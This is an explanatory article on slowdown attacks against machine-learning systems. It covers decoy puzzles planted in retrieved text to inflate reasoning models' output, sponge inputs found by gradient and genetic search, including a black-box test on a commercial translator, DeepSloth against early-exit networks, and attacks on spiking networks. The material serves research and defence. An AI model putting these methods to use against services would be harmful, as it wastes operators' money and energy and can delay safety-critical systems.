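# Slowdown attacks on machine-learning systems

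## What a slowdown attack is

A slowdown attack makes a machine-learning system use more computation, energy, time or money on an input than it should, often without changing the answer. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) attacked reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. It inserted decoy puzzles into the background text that the models consulted for factual questions. The models still answered correctly, but on one set of questions they generated up to 46 times as much hidden reasoning as usual.

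A slowdown attack makes inference (running a trained model on an input to get an output) take more time, energy or other resources. Researchers also call it a latency attack (latency is the time between sending an input and receiving the result), an energy-latency attack, a sponge attack, an efficiency-degradation attack or resource-consumption denial of service. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats all of these as names for one family. Victims include a company that pays for every piece of text its chatbot generates, a battery-powered sensor, and a car that has to recognise a pedestrian in time to brake.

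### Availability and integrity

Security engineers sort what they protect into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results stay correct) and availability (the service works when people need it). Extracting private training records from a model breaches confidentiality, and altering a 30 mph sign so that a car's camera system reads it as 60 breaches integrity. Slowdown attacks target availability, but so do some other attacks. For example, corrupting the training data until the model is useless arguably makes it unavailable too. Gu and colleagues use their term only for availability attacks that work by increasing the amount of computation a system does.

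Most early research on adversarial inputs, meaning inputs that someone has altered to make a model misbehave, concerned integrity. The field began with the finding that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a classifier name the wrong object, and wrong labels are easy to count. There was probably also less opportunity to attack availability, because a conventional image classifier scales every picture to the same size and runs the same layers on it, so every picture takes about the same amount of computation. Then engineers built networks that do less computation on easy inputs, and language models whose output has no fixed length. As Gu and colleagues point out, this gave whoever writes a query partial control over how much computation it takes.

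An attack on a model's accuracy need not slow it down. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) found in *A Panda?* that standard misclassification attacks often made networks with early stopping finish sooner, because the networks became confident in a wrong answer. Conversely, a slowdown attack can leave every answer unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy won't notice it.

### One expensive request instead of many cheap ones

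The usual way to take down an online service is to flood it with more requests than it can handle. Operators respond by limiting how many requests each customer may send, rejecting oversized ones and buying spare capacity. These defences do little against a single well-formed request of ordinary size that takes a hundred times more computation than other requests.

According to Gu and colleagues, the central mechanism of a slowdown attack is present when an input causes far more internal work than a normal input of the same outward size and settings. Floods of requests, huge files and naturally hard questions also use the operator's resources, but they lack that mismatch between how a request looks and how much work it causes. The distinction can be unclear in practice. The decoys in *OverThink* are themselves hard problems, but they count as an attack because the person who asked the question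 never wanted them solved.

Security researchers knew this pattern well before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) showed that many common programs run quickly on typical data but very slowly on the worst possible data, which an attacker can supply on purpose. Their main target was the hash table, which stores items in numbered buckets. A formula called the hash function computes each item's bucket from its contents. If the items spread out evenly, adding one takes about the same short time no matter how many the table already holds. If they all land in one bucket, the program has to compare each new item with every earlier one. That takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n items, or about four billion for 90,000 items.

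Ordinary data will essentially never do this by chance, but an attacker who knows the hash function can work out colliding items in advance. Crosby and Wallach spent about an hour of processor time preparing strings against two versions of the programming language Perl. Loading about 90,000 of them took almost two hours in the version they were meant for and less than two seconds in the other. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. A stream of 16 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem, made Bro drop 71% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect.

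Regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, have a similar weakness. Many matching programs try one way of fitting the pattern to the text, back up when it fails and try another. The web-security foundation OWASP warns in *Regular expression Denial of Service* that the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the input. This can happen without an attacker. One badly written pattern in a firewall rule caused a 27-minute worldwide failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, according to Graham-Cumming's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*. A simplified version of the pattern in that report needs 23 steps to match a string of three characters and 555 to match one of twenty-two, so a string about seven times as long takes about 24 times as many steps.

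Kumar and colleagues name these algorithmic complexity attacks as their inspiration. The two kinds of attack are very similar, except that a hash table's worst-case running time is easy to prove. Gu and colleagues caution that most studies of neural networks search for slow inputs and report the slowest they found, which is seldom proven to be the slowest possible.

### Why some inputs cost more than others

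Many of the intermediate values in a neural network are zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that produces fewer zeros therefore uses more energy on these chips. Ordinary graphics processors generally do not skip scattered zeros, so such an input gains an attacker little there. Some networks are also designed to skip part of their computation. An early-exit network stops at an intermediate layer once its confidence is high enough. Other designs drop parts of the input that seem unimportant, or send each part through only a few of many sub-networks. The network makes these choices separately for each input, so an attacker can try to craft inputs that make it do more computation.

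Object detectors, which draw boxes around things such as cars and pedestrians, have a different weak point, a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). The detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, and NMS then removes duplicates that mark the same object. Common versions of NMS compare boxes with one another, so the work can grow with the square of the number of boxes. Going from 100 boxes to 1,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 499,500.

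With language models, the length of the output usually matters most. These models read and write tokens, units of text that are roughly a short word or part of one. To answer a request, the model first processes the whole prompt and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next token. This repeats until the software picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches the output limit, the largest number of tokens the operator allows for one request.

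A response of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 rounds, and nobody knows the number beforehand. The server keeps the processed context in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid redoing old work. Each new round still has to read from that memory, so later rounds tend to take somewhat longer than early ones. An attacker can add rounds by making the end-of-sequence token less likely at each round or by giving the model more to write about. Reasoning models give attackers more opportunity because they generate reasoning tokens before the final answer, and many services bill for these tokens without showing them.

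Even the visible length of a text is a poor guide to the number of rounds. A model can usually write a word as one token or as several smaller ones, and the reader sees the same word. In *FragToken*, Xu (2026) trained four language models to use the fragmented spellings more often. On average, their outputs took 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens, with only a minor loss in answer quality.

Finally, a request can be slow because of other requests on the same server. Users share the server's processors and memory, so one user's long request may delay other users' normal ones.

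### How an attacker finds an expensive input

An attacker who has a copy of the model can use gradients, as engineers do to train it. In training, the gradient measures how a small change in each of the model's weights (its learned numbers) would affect the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For an image, this gives the direction in which to change each pixel.

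Running time is hard to optimise directly because a layer either runs or does not, and the number of tokens changes in whole steps. The attacker needs a smooth quantity that correlates with the amount of computation, such as the network's uncertainty at each early exit or the improbability of the end-of-sequence token. Haque (2020), in *ILFO*, used a network's intermediate outputs as a stand-in for its energy consumption. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Latency Attacks*, observe that an attacker can often keep an existing method for causing misclassification and change only the quantity it maximises.

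Write x for the original image, v for the perturbation (the small change the attacker adds to it) and C for the stand-in for cost. The attacker starts with v at zero and repeats one line:

new v = clip( v + α · sign( gradient of C at x + v ) )

The sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down. The number α sets the size of the step, and "clip" limits how far each pixel can move from its original value, so that the picture still looks normal. Hong and colleagues used a limit of 0.03, which is 3% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.01 and a pixel starts at 0.50. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, then stops because it has reached the limit. Each pixel changes only slightly, but thousands of them move in the direction that raises C. Text needs a modified procedure because words can't be changed by small amounts. Attackers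 can instead use the gradient to rank possible word substitutions and then test the best ones.

An attacker who doesn't have the weights can search by trial and error. A genetic algorithm sends a pool of inputs to the service, times each response, discards the inputs that were answered quickly, and combines and alters the slow ones to make the next pool. This can take a great many queries, and network delays make the timings less accurate. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. With language models, a person can do much of the search by hand, starting from a type of problem that tends to produce long reasoning and looking for variants that make it longer.

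A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, a grey-box attacker knows its design but not its exact weights, and a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe results. White-box experiments dominate the early literature because the attacker can optimise inputs directly. These experiments are good evidence that a weakness exists, but weaker evidence that a stranger could exploit it in a commercial service that keeps its weights secret. Secrecy is not complete protection, since Gu and colleagues cite attacks guided only by response time.

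### Routes of delivery

The attacker also has to get the input that causes the extra computation, or some other form of tampering, to the system. How they do this is a separate question from which part of the system slows down. A language model may generate too many tokens because of a crafted prompt, a doctored web page, bad training data or a few altered bits in its weights, and the extra computation is much the same in each case. The table summarizes the pairings that Gu and colleagues found in the literature.

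| Route | What the attacker controls | What attacks have made expensive this way |
|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Pixels, sound, laser-scanner data or text | Multiplications by zero, optional layers, candidate boxes, object tracking, output length |
| Physical object | A printed patch, a sticker on a lens, a projected image | Candidate boxes, object tracking |
| Prompt | The text or image sent to a language model | Output and reasoning length, routing between sub-networks, server queues and memory |
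| Retrieved document | A web page, file or tool description that the system reads | Output and reasoning length, number of calls an agent makes |
| Message | Data from another vehicle or another AI agent | Combining sensor data from several vehicles, number of calls an agent makes |
| Training data | Some or all of the examples a model learns from | Multiplications by zero, early exits, candidate boxes, output length |
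| Weights | Stored values, or single bits in the hardware | Multiplications by zero, candidate boxes, output length |

The routes differ greatly in what the attacker needs. Anyone with an account can send a prompt. An attacker using a retrieved document only needs a page that the system is likely to read, and other people's questions then trigger the attack. Tampering with training data or weights takes deeper access, but the effect can persist across every later input. Slowdown figures alone don't show how practical an attack is, since a projector aimed at a road and a typed prompt can both cause a tenfold slowdown without being equally practical.

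### The amplification factor

Most papers sum up an attack by its amplification factor, the cost of an attacked input divided by the cost of a comparable normal one. Gu and colleagues define it as

amplification factor = M(attacked input) / median of M over comparable normal inputs

where M is whatever the researcher measures: tokens, arithmetic operations, joules, seconds. "Comparable" means the same model, settings and hardware, and a similar task and input length. When the attacker has built the input by altering a particular original, that original goes in the denominator instead.

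Suppose a model generates 200, 240, 260, 300 and 900 tokens in response to five ordinary questions, and 5,200 in response to an attacked question. The median of the five is 260, so the factor is 20. For the same attack, using the mean, 380, would give a factor of just under 14, and a researcher who used only the shortest response could report 26. If the normal figure is close to zero, the ratio can become enormous and nearly meaningless, and Gu and colleagues recommend giving the absolute figures as well.

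A factor for one measure does not convert directly into a factor for another. If each question in the example comes with 10,000 tokens of background documents, and the price is \$1 per million tokens read and \$5 per million generated, the normal request costs 1.13 cents and the attacked one 3.6 cents. The attack multiplies the output tokens by 20 but the bill by only about 3.2, because reading the documents costs the same either way. If the service takes half a second to start and a fiftieth of a second per token, the wait grows from 5.7 seconds to 104.5, a factor of about 18.

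How much the victim notices depends on how much of the total time the attacked step takes. In Crosby and Wallach's measurements, an attack on Bro raised the processor time spent in the hash table from 0.02 minutes to 43.78, roughly 2,000-fold. Bro also does other work, so its total processor time rose by a factor of only about 52, from 0.86 minutes to 44.5. Their attack on the hash table in Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, lengthened the job from 10.55 minutes to 14.57, a factor of less than 1.4. The effect on energy also depends on the hardware, since a chip that cannot skip zeros may use about the same energy on an input that would make other chips use more.

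The factor also leaves out what the attacker spent. Gu and colleagues want studies to report the one-time cost of developing an attack, including failed attempts, separately from the cost of each use. In the example above, the attacked request costs the victim about 2.5 cents extra. If the attacker spent \$50 preparing a web page that causes this, about 2,000 requests have to pass through the page before the victim has lost as much as the attacker spent. That could take an afternoon on a popular page and may never happen on an obscure one. The Perl strings show how favourable the ratio can be to the attacker, who prepares for an hour once and then takes up two hours of the victim's time with each use. Most of the papers in the survey report only the victim's losses. Comparing costs isn't always useful, because someone who wants to delay a single car's brakes may not care what the attack costs.

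### When the field began

Several groups described slowdown attacks on neural networks within months of one another in 2020. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, which Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan submitted in April, targeted the savings from skipping zeros. Haque's ILFO targeted networks that skip some of their layers. Sponge examples, inputs that increase a model's energy use or delay, followed in June. In October, Hong and colleagues released DeepSloth, which keeps a network from stopping early. The sponge-example team wrote in *How to jam neural networks*, a post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that earlier attacks on machine learning had targeted integrity or confidentiality. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues credit that team with bringing availability into the study of neural networks.

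Press coverage began a little later, in May 2021, when TechCentral.ie's *Researchers show how hackers can easily ‘clog up’ neural networks* presented DeepSloth as a new method of attack, which was fair at the time. Researchers had extended the idea to machine translation and image captioning by 2022, object detectors by 2023, and models that take both images and text by 2024. Kumar and colleagues released the first version of their attack on reasoning models in February 2025, and Xu's work on fragmented tokens dates from September 2026.

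## Inputs that raise the energy cost of a single pass

A sponge example is an input that an attacker designs to make a neural network use as much energy or time as possible. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues coined the term in *Sponge Examples* (2020). They kept the size of the inputs fixed (the number of characters in a text or pixels in an image) and tested how much the energy or time used could still vary. They often got increases of about 30 times with language models, but got increases of a few percent with image classifiers.

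Much of this gap comes from how an input can affect the energy a chip uses, which is roughly

energy = (static power + α · C · V² · f) · time

Static power is what the circuits draw when idle. The other term is the power they draw by switching, where C is their electrical capacitance, V the voltage, f the clock frequency, and α the activity factor, or how much of the circuitry is switching. Someone who only supplies inputs can't set the voltage or the clock frequency, but can affect α and how long the computation takes. A text that puts the model through more steps mainly adds time, while an image that leaves fewer zeros for the chip to skip mainly raises α. There is a lot of room to add time, but α has a fixed maximum.

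### More tokens from the same number of characters

Common words usually become one token each, while unfamiliar ones break into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "athazagoraphobia", which has 16 letters and becomes four tokens. With one typing error, it becomes seven. A string of the same length with no recognisable word parts can become 16.

A translation model uses all the input tokens and all the output tokens so far in each round of generation, so the total work grows roughly with the product of the two lengths. A string that doubles both lengths will about quadruple the work. Strange text therefore helps the attacker more if it also leads to a long translation, because both lengths increase.

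### Fewer zeros for the chip to skip

Many image classifiers follow most of their layers with a function called ReLU, which computes max(0, x), turning negative values into zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. A chip with zero-skipping omits multiplications by these zeros and can also compress them when it moves data to and from memory. Shumailov and colleagues assume that one multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and that fetching one number from main memory uses 1,950, so avoiding memory traffic can save far more energy than avoiding arithmetic. Activation density is the share of values that are not zero, and activation sparsity is the share that are zero.

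Ordinary GPUs gain little from scattered zeros because they apply the same instruction to large blocks of numbers at once. Some GPUs do exploit zeros in the weights. In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Müller and Quiring (2024) mention Nvidia's A100, which can run faster when two of every four weights are zero. A sponge image can't remove this speedup because the weights are the same for every input. Müller and Quiring also cite phone chips and a program for ordinary CPUs that benefit from zero activations and are therefore possible targets.

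The attack also depends on the network producing zeros in its activations. Some activation functions rarely output exactly zero. *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024), which concerns tampering with a model's weights, points out that a layer with such a function gets no benefit from zero-skipping, so an attacker has almost nothing to gain by targeting it.

### Two ways to search

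Shumailov and colleagues used gradients to find sponge images for models whose weights they had. They ran an image through the network, recorded the activations of every layer, and computed

total = ‖a₁‖ + ‖a₂‖ + … + ‖a_L‖

where a₁ to a_L are the activations of the L layers and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. They then changed the pixels to raise this total with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses several recent gradients to estimate how far to move as well as in which direction.

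The total is an imperfect measure of the number of non-zero values. Suppose a layer outputs 0, 3 and 4, which gives 5. Doubling the outputs to 0, 6 and 8 gives 10 without removing the zero, whereas changing the zero to 1 gives only about 5.1. The search can therefore raise the total by making large values larger, which doesn't change the chip's energy use. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022), which plants the slowdown during training instead, uses a formula that comes closer to counting. It adds up a²/(a² + σ) for each activation a, with a very small σ, so any clearly non-zero value contributes about 1 no matter how large it is.

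For language models the team used a genetic algorithm, which also works on images. The main experiments started from a pool of 1,000 random inputs. In each round the team measured how much energy each input used and kept the top 10% as parents. To combine two texts, they joined the left part of one to the right part of the other, and sometimes swapped the two parts. To combine two images, they took some pixels from each at random. They then randomly changed a few words or pixels in the offspring.

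Each input's score was an estimate of the number of operations if the weights were accessible, and otherwise the energy or time measured from outside. Energy was the steadier guide because time depended more on the state of the hardware. Most of the text searches levelled off within about 100 rounds.

The genetic algorithm found the weakness in tokenisation without any hint, inserting backslashes that broke words into more tokens. Joining two parents sometimes put two ordinary characters next to each other in the middle, wasting the chance of a split, so the team added a random swap. For images, random noise produces more zeros than photographs do, so adding noise everywhere undid the progress of earlier rounds. The team instead changed only 1% of the pixels each time, and kept images from at least 20 object classes in the pool.

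### Large factors for language models

Shumailov and colleagues measured energy on an Intel Xeon CPU and a GeForce 1080 Ti GPU with the manufacturers' monitoring tools. They wrote a simulator for a chip with zero-skipping. It counts operations and memory accesses and converts the counts to energy, but it can't estimate time. The table gives the figures for sponge examples found by the search that used the model's weights, divided by the figures for natural text of the same length. One column gives the same ratio for random strings.

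| Task | Characters | GPU energy, random text | GPU energy, sponge | GPU time, sponge | Simulated chip energy, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 | 1.53 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 | 1.51 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 | 14.22 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 | 4.74 |
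| English to German, 2016 task | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 | 30.83 |
| English to German, 2018 task | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 | 30.55 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 | 25.26 |

The simulated chip and the real GPU gave fairly similar results on translation. This makes sense if the extra energy goes to additional rounds of generation, which use a lot of energy on any hardware. For the two sentence-judging tasks, random text was almost as effective as optimised text, so an attacker would hardly need to search for inputs. The pronoun task became more vulnerable as inputs got longer, with the GPU energy factor rising from 8.9 at 15 characters to 26.6 at 50.

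For the German and Russian translators, the sponge examples all used almost exactly the same amount of energy on the simulated chip, while the energy for natural sentences varied by a fifth to a third. Most likely, every sponge example ran until the translator reached its output limit. If so, the factors near 30 mostly reflect that limit and would have been different under another one. Later attacks on generative models targeted output length directly.

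The examples carried over to other models, but with much weaker effects. In one test, strings that the team evolved against an English-to-German translator raised its energy use 41-fold on the GPU and 34-fold on the CPU, where running time rose from 0.52 to 13.6 seconds. The same strings raised GPU energy use by factors of 1.8 to 2.8 on three other translators that the search had never queried. The team warns that energy and time sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations. The exact factors are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

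### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator, knowing nothing about the model behind it. They limited each input to 50 characters, although the service accepted 10,000. They ran the genetic algorithm for 50 rounds, starting with a pool of 500 strings and scoring each string by its response time. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, and the slowest sponge example took about 6 seconds, a factor of 6,000. They repeated the search four times and found very slow inputs each time. The service translated some 50-character inputs into text thousands of characters long.

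This is still strong evidence that in 2020 an outsider could find inputs that a real service processed very slowly. The factor needs some care, because it divides the slowest response by an average one, and the average is tiny. On the team's own GPU, a local translator took about 56 milliseconds for a natural sentence. Azure's average of 1 millisecond may mean that it answered some requests from a cache or that the timing left out part of the work. The team suspected caching, since slow strings often became fast when resent. They did not measure the energy Azure used, but inferred from their other experiments that it had also risen by a factor in the thousands.

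The attack took about 200,000 queries, which the team sent one at a time and at night to limit the burden on the data centre. They paid for the service and informed Microsoft afterwards.

### Small factors for image classifiers

The vision experiments covered seven common classifiers. These resize every image to the same dimensions, so an attacker can target only density. Shumailov and colleagues report that the attack images used 1% to 3% more energy than natural photographs on the simulated chip. Gradient-based attacks usually raised energy use more than the genetic algorithm, whose images for MobileNetV2, a network for phones, used slightly less energy than natural photographs.

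On real hardware the effect was harder to see. The GPU sped up, got hot and slowed down again, and its energy readings varied by more than 15%, enough to hide a change of a few percent. On a CPU, sponge images for MobileNetV2 took 1.5% more energy to process, and it took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image to show the difference reliably. The paper reports an increase of more than 7% for the same comparison on the simulated chip. That figure fits a comparison with random noise better than one with photographs, so the CPU increase over photographs was probably less than 1.5%.

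The figures are low partly because zero-skipping saves a limited amount of energy to begin with. For ResNet-18, it reduces the energy of processing a natural photograph to 87.1% of the amount used without skipping. An image that produced no zeros could therefore raise the energy by a factor of at most 1/0.871, or about 1.15. DenseNet-161 gains the most from skipping, at 71.1%, and its ceiling is about 1.41. Actual sponge images stayed far below these ceilings, raising ResNet-18 from 87.1% to 89.9% and DenseNet-161 from 71.1% to 72.6%. By the paper's figures, the best images undid between a twentieth and a fifth of the saving, depending on the network, although the team wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper that they could neutralise the improvements that accelerators bring to computer vision.

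Few researchers have tested the vision attack independently. Te Lintelo and colleagues repeat the original 3% maximum for image classifiers rather than measuring it again. They left sponge examples out of their own comparison, saying that the lack of public code made the attack harder to reproduce, although Shumailov and colleagues say they released their code. Müller and Quiring rewrote both search methods from scratch and tried them on the same seven networks. On average, their genetic algorithm reached densities 0.038 higher than the original paper reports (on a scale from 0 to 1), and their gradient method reached densities 0.023 lower. They did not measure energy, so their results support the original claim that inputs can raise density but do not show how much extra energy this uses.

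They also found that the search was mostly unnecessary. The images it produced had large areas of flat colour, so they tried making flat images directly, with every pixel close to one shade. On ResNet-18, an average photograph gave a density of 0.592, the two search methods 0.668 and 0.672, and flat images 0.710. On DenseNet-161, the searches did slightly better, at 0.467 and 0.464 against 0.462 for flat images. Each optimised image took between 23 and 136 minutes of computing, and a flat one took practically none. Picking the densest photographs from a standard collection worked nearly as well on most of the networks, and would look less suspicious.

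Flat images work because of the steps that come before ReLU. A convolutional layer slides small pattern detectors over the image, and where there is no pattern they respond with values near zero. A step called batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these values, using numbers that training has fixed. For each detector, this sets a threshold:

threshold = m − β · s / γ

where m and s are the average and the spread of that detector's responses during training, and γ and β are the scale and shift that the network learned. With a positive γ, a response above the threshold comes out of ReLU as a non-zero value. Müller and Quiring found that the thresholds are more often negative than positive. Suppose one is −0.2. A flat image whose responses all lie between −0.1 and 0.1 passes completely. A detailed image with responses spread evenly from −3 to 3 loses almost half of them. The effect weakens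 in deeper layers, where the input has less control over the values, and no single image can suit every detector.

An earlier observation is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Shumailov and colleagues report that, in ResNet-18, photographs of greenhouses and howler monkeys produce the densest activations, and photographs of wings and spotlights produce the sparsest. Wings and spotlights usually have plain backgrounds, so under this explanation one would expect their photographs to be among the densest. Neither paper resolves this conflict.

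### Spiking networks

Neurons in a spiking neural network communicate through brief pulses called spikes. Each neuron adds up the spikes it receives and fires one of its own when the total crosses a threshold. On chips made for these networks, such as Intel's Loihi, a silent neuron requires almost no computation. A neuron with 200 outgoing connections that fires five times causes 1,000 synaptic operations, the usual measure of energy use. Normal activity is very sparse, so the number of spikes has much more room to grow than the activation density of an image classifier.

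Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three spiking neural networks, which recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. The inputs are recordings in which each position at each moment holds either a spike or nothing. Knowing all the weights, the researchers searched for spikes to add or remove. Their objective rewards every neuron for firing at every time step, rewards the output for keeping the original answer, and penalises changes to the input. The attack multiplied synaptic operations by 1.50, 1.61 and 2.60 on the three networks, and at least 98% of the answers stayed the same. For the gestures, it changed only about 0.11% of the input. The two digit networks reached their decisions earlier under attack, so a monitor that checks for delays would miss it. In 2022, Krithivasan's group increased spikes by similar factors, but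 on ordinary images that software converts into spikes.

An attacker could hardly use this method on a live device, though. Finding the best altered version of one 1.45-second gesture took about four minutes on an A100. The attack drains an estimated 13 millijoules from the target device, while a processor that draws a few hundred watts uses tens of thousands of joules in four minutes.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also built a single fixed pattern of changes for each network that works on every input. It takes about a minute to compute, and an attacker could apply it through a tampered sensor driver or perhaps a fixed light in the camera's view. It is much weaker, with factors of 1.19, 1.24 and 1.09, and easier to notice, because accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.35 percentage points. Reusable patterns may be harder still to make for conventional networks. According to Raptis and Stratigopoulos,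 Phantom Sponges, a 2023 attack on object detectors, began as a failed attempt to raise the energy use of the detector's main network with such a pattern.

The energy figures for spiking networks are estimates based on 23.6 picojoules per synaptic operation. They leave out the power the chip draws regardless of spikes, so the proportional increase on a real device would probably be smaller. For the gesture network, the fixed pattern adds 0.81 millijoules to the 8.98 millijoules that a normal input uses. At one gesture per second, the pattern adds 70 joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year, which is less than half the charge of a typical phone battery.

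## Networks that adjust their effort to the input

An attacker can increase computation much more in a network that skips layers on easy images than in an ordinary image classifier. If the network usually stops a quarter of the way through, an input that makes it run to the end takes four times as much computation.

### How early exit saves computation

An early-exit network has small classifiers, called internal classifiers, attached to some of its intermediate layers. Like the classifier at the end of the network, each assigns a probability to every possible label. The network runs its first few layers on an image and then the first internal classifier. If one label gets a probability above a set threshold, say 90%, the network returns that label and stops. Otherwise it runs the next group of layers and tries the next internal classifier. If it reaches the final classifier, it returns the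 most probable label even if that probability is below the threshold. Some designs instead use the entropy of the probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the labels, and stop when it is low.

Suppose a network has exits at 25%, 50% and 100% of its full cost, and that 60%, 25% and 15% of inputs leave at them. The average cost is

0.60 × 25% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 100% = 42.5%

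of the full network. An attack that forces every input to the end raises the average cost by a factor of 100/42.5, or about 2.35. No attack on the exits can do better than that across all inputs. For a single input the factor depends on where it would have left: four for the first exit, two for the second, and one for the inputs that were going to the end anyway.

### Taking the saving back

ILFO, the first attack on networks that adapt to the input, targets those in which small gates use intermediate values to switch later blocks on or off. Haque reports that slightly altered images restored up to 100% of the computation that skipping had saved. The average was lower on at least one network. *GradAuto* (2022), which introduced a stronger attack of the same type, reports that ILFO restored a little over 80% of the computation saved by a network called SkipNet in two tests. If a network normally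 skips half its work, restoring 84% of the saved computation raises the total from 50% to 92% of the full network's computation, a factor of 1.84.

DeepSloth, the attack by Hong and colleagues, does the same to early exits. Confidence in a wrong label also stops the network early, so DeepSloth makes every internal classifier unsure. Its target is the uniform distribution, in which all m labels have the same probability, 1/m. For each internal classifier, the attacker computes the cross-entropy between this target and the classifier's actual probabilities p:

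H = −(1/m) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_m)

H, the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and a classifier's output, is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With ten labels, a classifier that gives one label 91% and the others 1% each has an H of 4.15, and one that gives every label 10% has an H of 2.30. The attacker adds up H over all the internal classifiers and changes the pixels in 30 small steps to lower the total. A uniform output has both the lowest confidence and the highest entropy, so the same objective works whether the network stops at high confidence or at low entropy.

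Hong and colleagues compare networks with different exits by plotting the share of test images that have exited by each fraction of the full computation. They call the area under this curve the network's efficacy. It is close to 1 if nearly all images exit immediately and close to 0 if nearly all run through the whole network. If the curve for the example above is drawn in steps, its area is 0.575, exactly the average fraction of computation saved. Hong and colleagues join the points with straight lines, so their scores only approximate this saving.

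They tested MSDNet, a network designed for early exit, and early-exit versions of three standard classifiers. The table gives efficacy and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with thresholds that keep accuracy within 5% of each network's best.

| Perturbation | MSDNet | VGG-16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 / 85% | 0.77 / 88% | 0.83 / 87% |
| A separate one for each image | 0.06 / 17% | 0.01 / 13% | 0.01 / 12% |
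| One for each class | 0.82 / 32% | 0.47 / 35% | 0.60 / 30% |
| One for all images | 0.85 / 65% | 0.62 / 65% | 0.73 / 61% |

Perturbations computed for each image removed practically all of the saving. The resulting slowdown depends on how much the network saved before the attack. If efficacy roughly equals the saving, VGG-16's efficacy of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 implies a maximum slowdown factor of somewhat over four. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, VGG-16's efficacy before the attack was only 0.39, which implies a maximum of about 1.6.

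The attack also cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 12% and 17%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, so an operator who checks the answers would notice something wrong. An attacker can avoid most of this side effect. When Hong and colleagues adjusted the target to slightly favour the correct label, VGG-16 kept 81% accuracy with an efficacy of only 0.02.

### Who could use DeepSloth

The attacker has to alter images on their way to the network, for example by compromising a camera. Computing one perturbation also takes many forward and backward passes through the network, while the resulting image adds only part of one forward pass to the victim's computation. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the attack unattractive. They propose reusing perturbations or targeting victims for whom a late exit does harm beyond the extra computation.

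A reusable perturbation took two seconds to compute from 250 training images, and the attacker can then add it to any picture. It is much weaker, though, as the table shows. It reduced MSDNet's efficacy only from 0.89 to 0.85, hardly more than the effect of random noise, which reduced efficacy by at most 3% across the networks. Perturbations computed for a single class worked better, but the attacker needs to know what is in front of the camera.

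Hong and colleagues also found that perturbations made on a substitute network can slow the victim, but do only a fraction of the damage possible with full knowledge of it. Images made for MSDNet reduced VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, while images made for VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet. A substitute VGG-16 trained on half of the victim's training data reduced efficacy to 0.45, and one trained on a tenth reduced it to 0.66. Images made for MSDNet also worked on SkipNet, which has no internal classifiers. They cut its accuracy from about 94% to 37% and its computational savings from about 50% to 32%, so it did 1.36 times as much computation.

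In the other scenario, a small device runs the first part of MSDNet and sends an image to the cloud only if the first exit's confidence is too low. A round trip to a nearby data centre took about 11 milliseconds. The device normally sent 5% of the CIFAR-10 images and 67% of the Tiny ImageNet images, for average delays of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack, it sent 96% and 99.97%, which raised both averages to about 11 milliseconds.

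In their abstract, Hong and colleagues give the slowdown in this scenario as 1.5 to 5 times. Their description of the experiment compares the delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds that the attacker's GPU spends on each image, not with normal operation, as Gu and colleagues also point out. This baseline is consistent with the added delays of about 10.5 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on Tiny ImageNet, which are 5.3 and 1.8 times the GPU's 2 milliseconds. Compared with normal operation, the delay grew about 20-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet. These figures cover only the network connection, not computing time, so the 20-fold figure probably overstates how much longer a user would wait.

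### Why adversarial training is a poor defence

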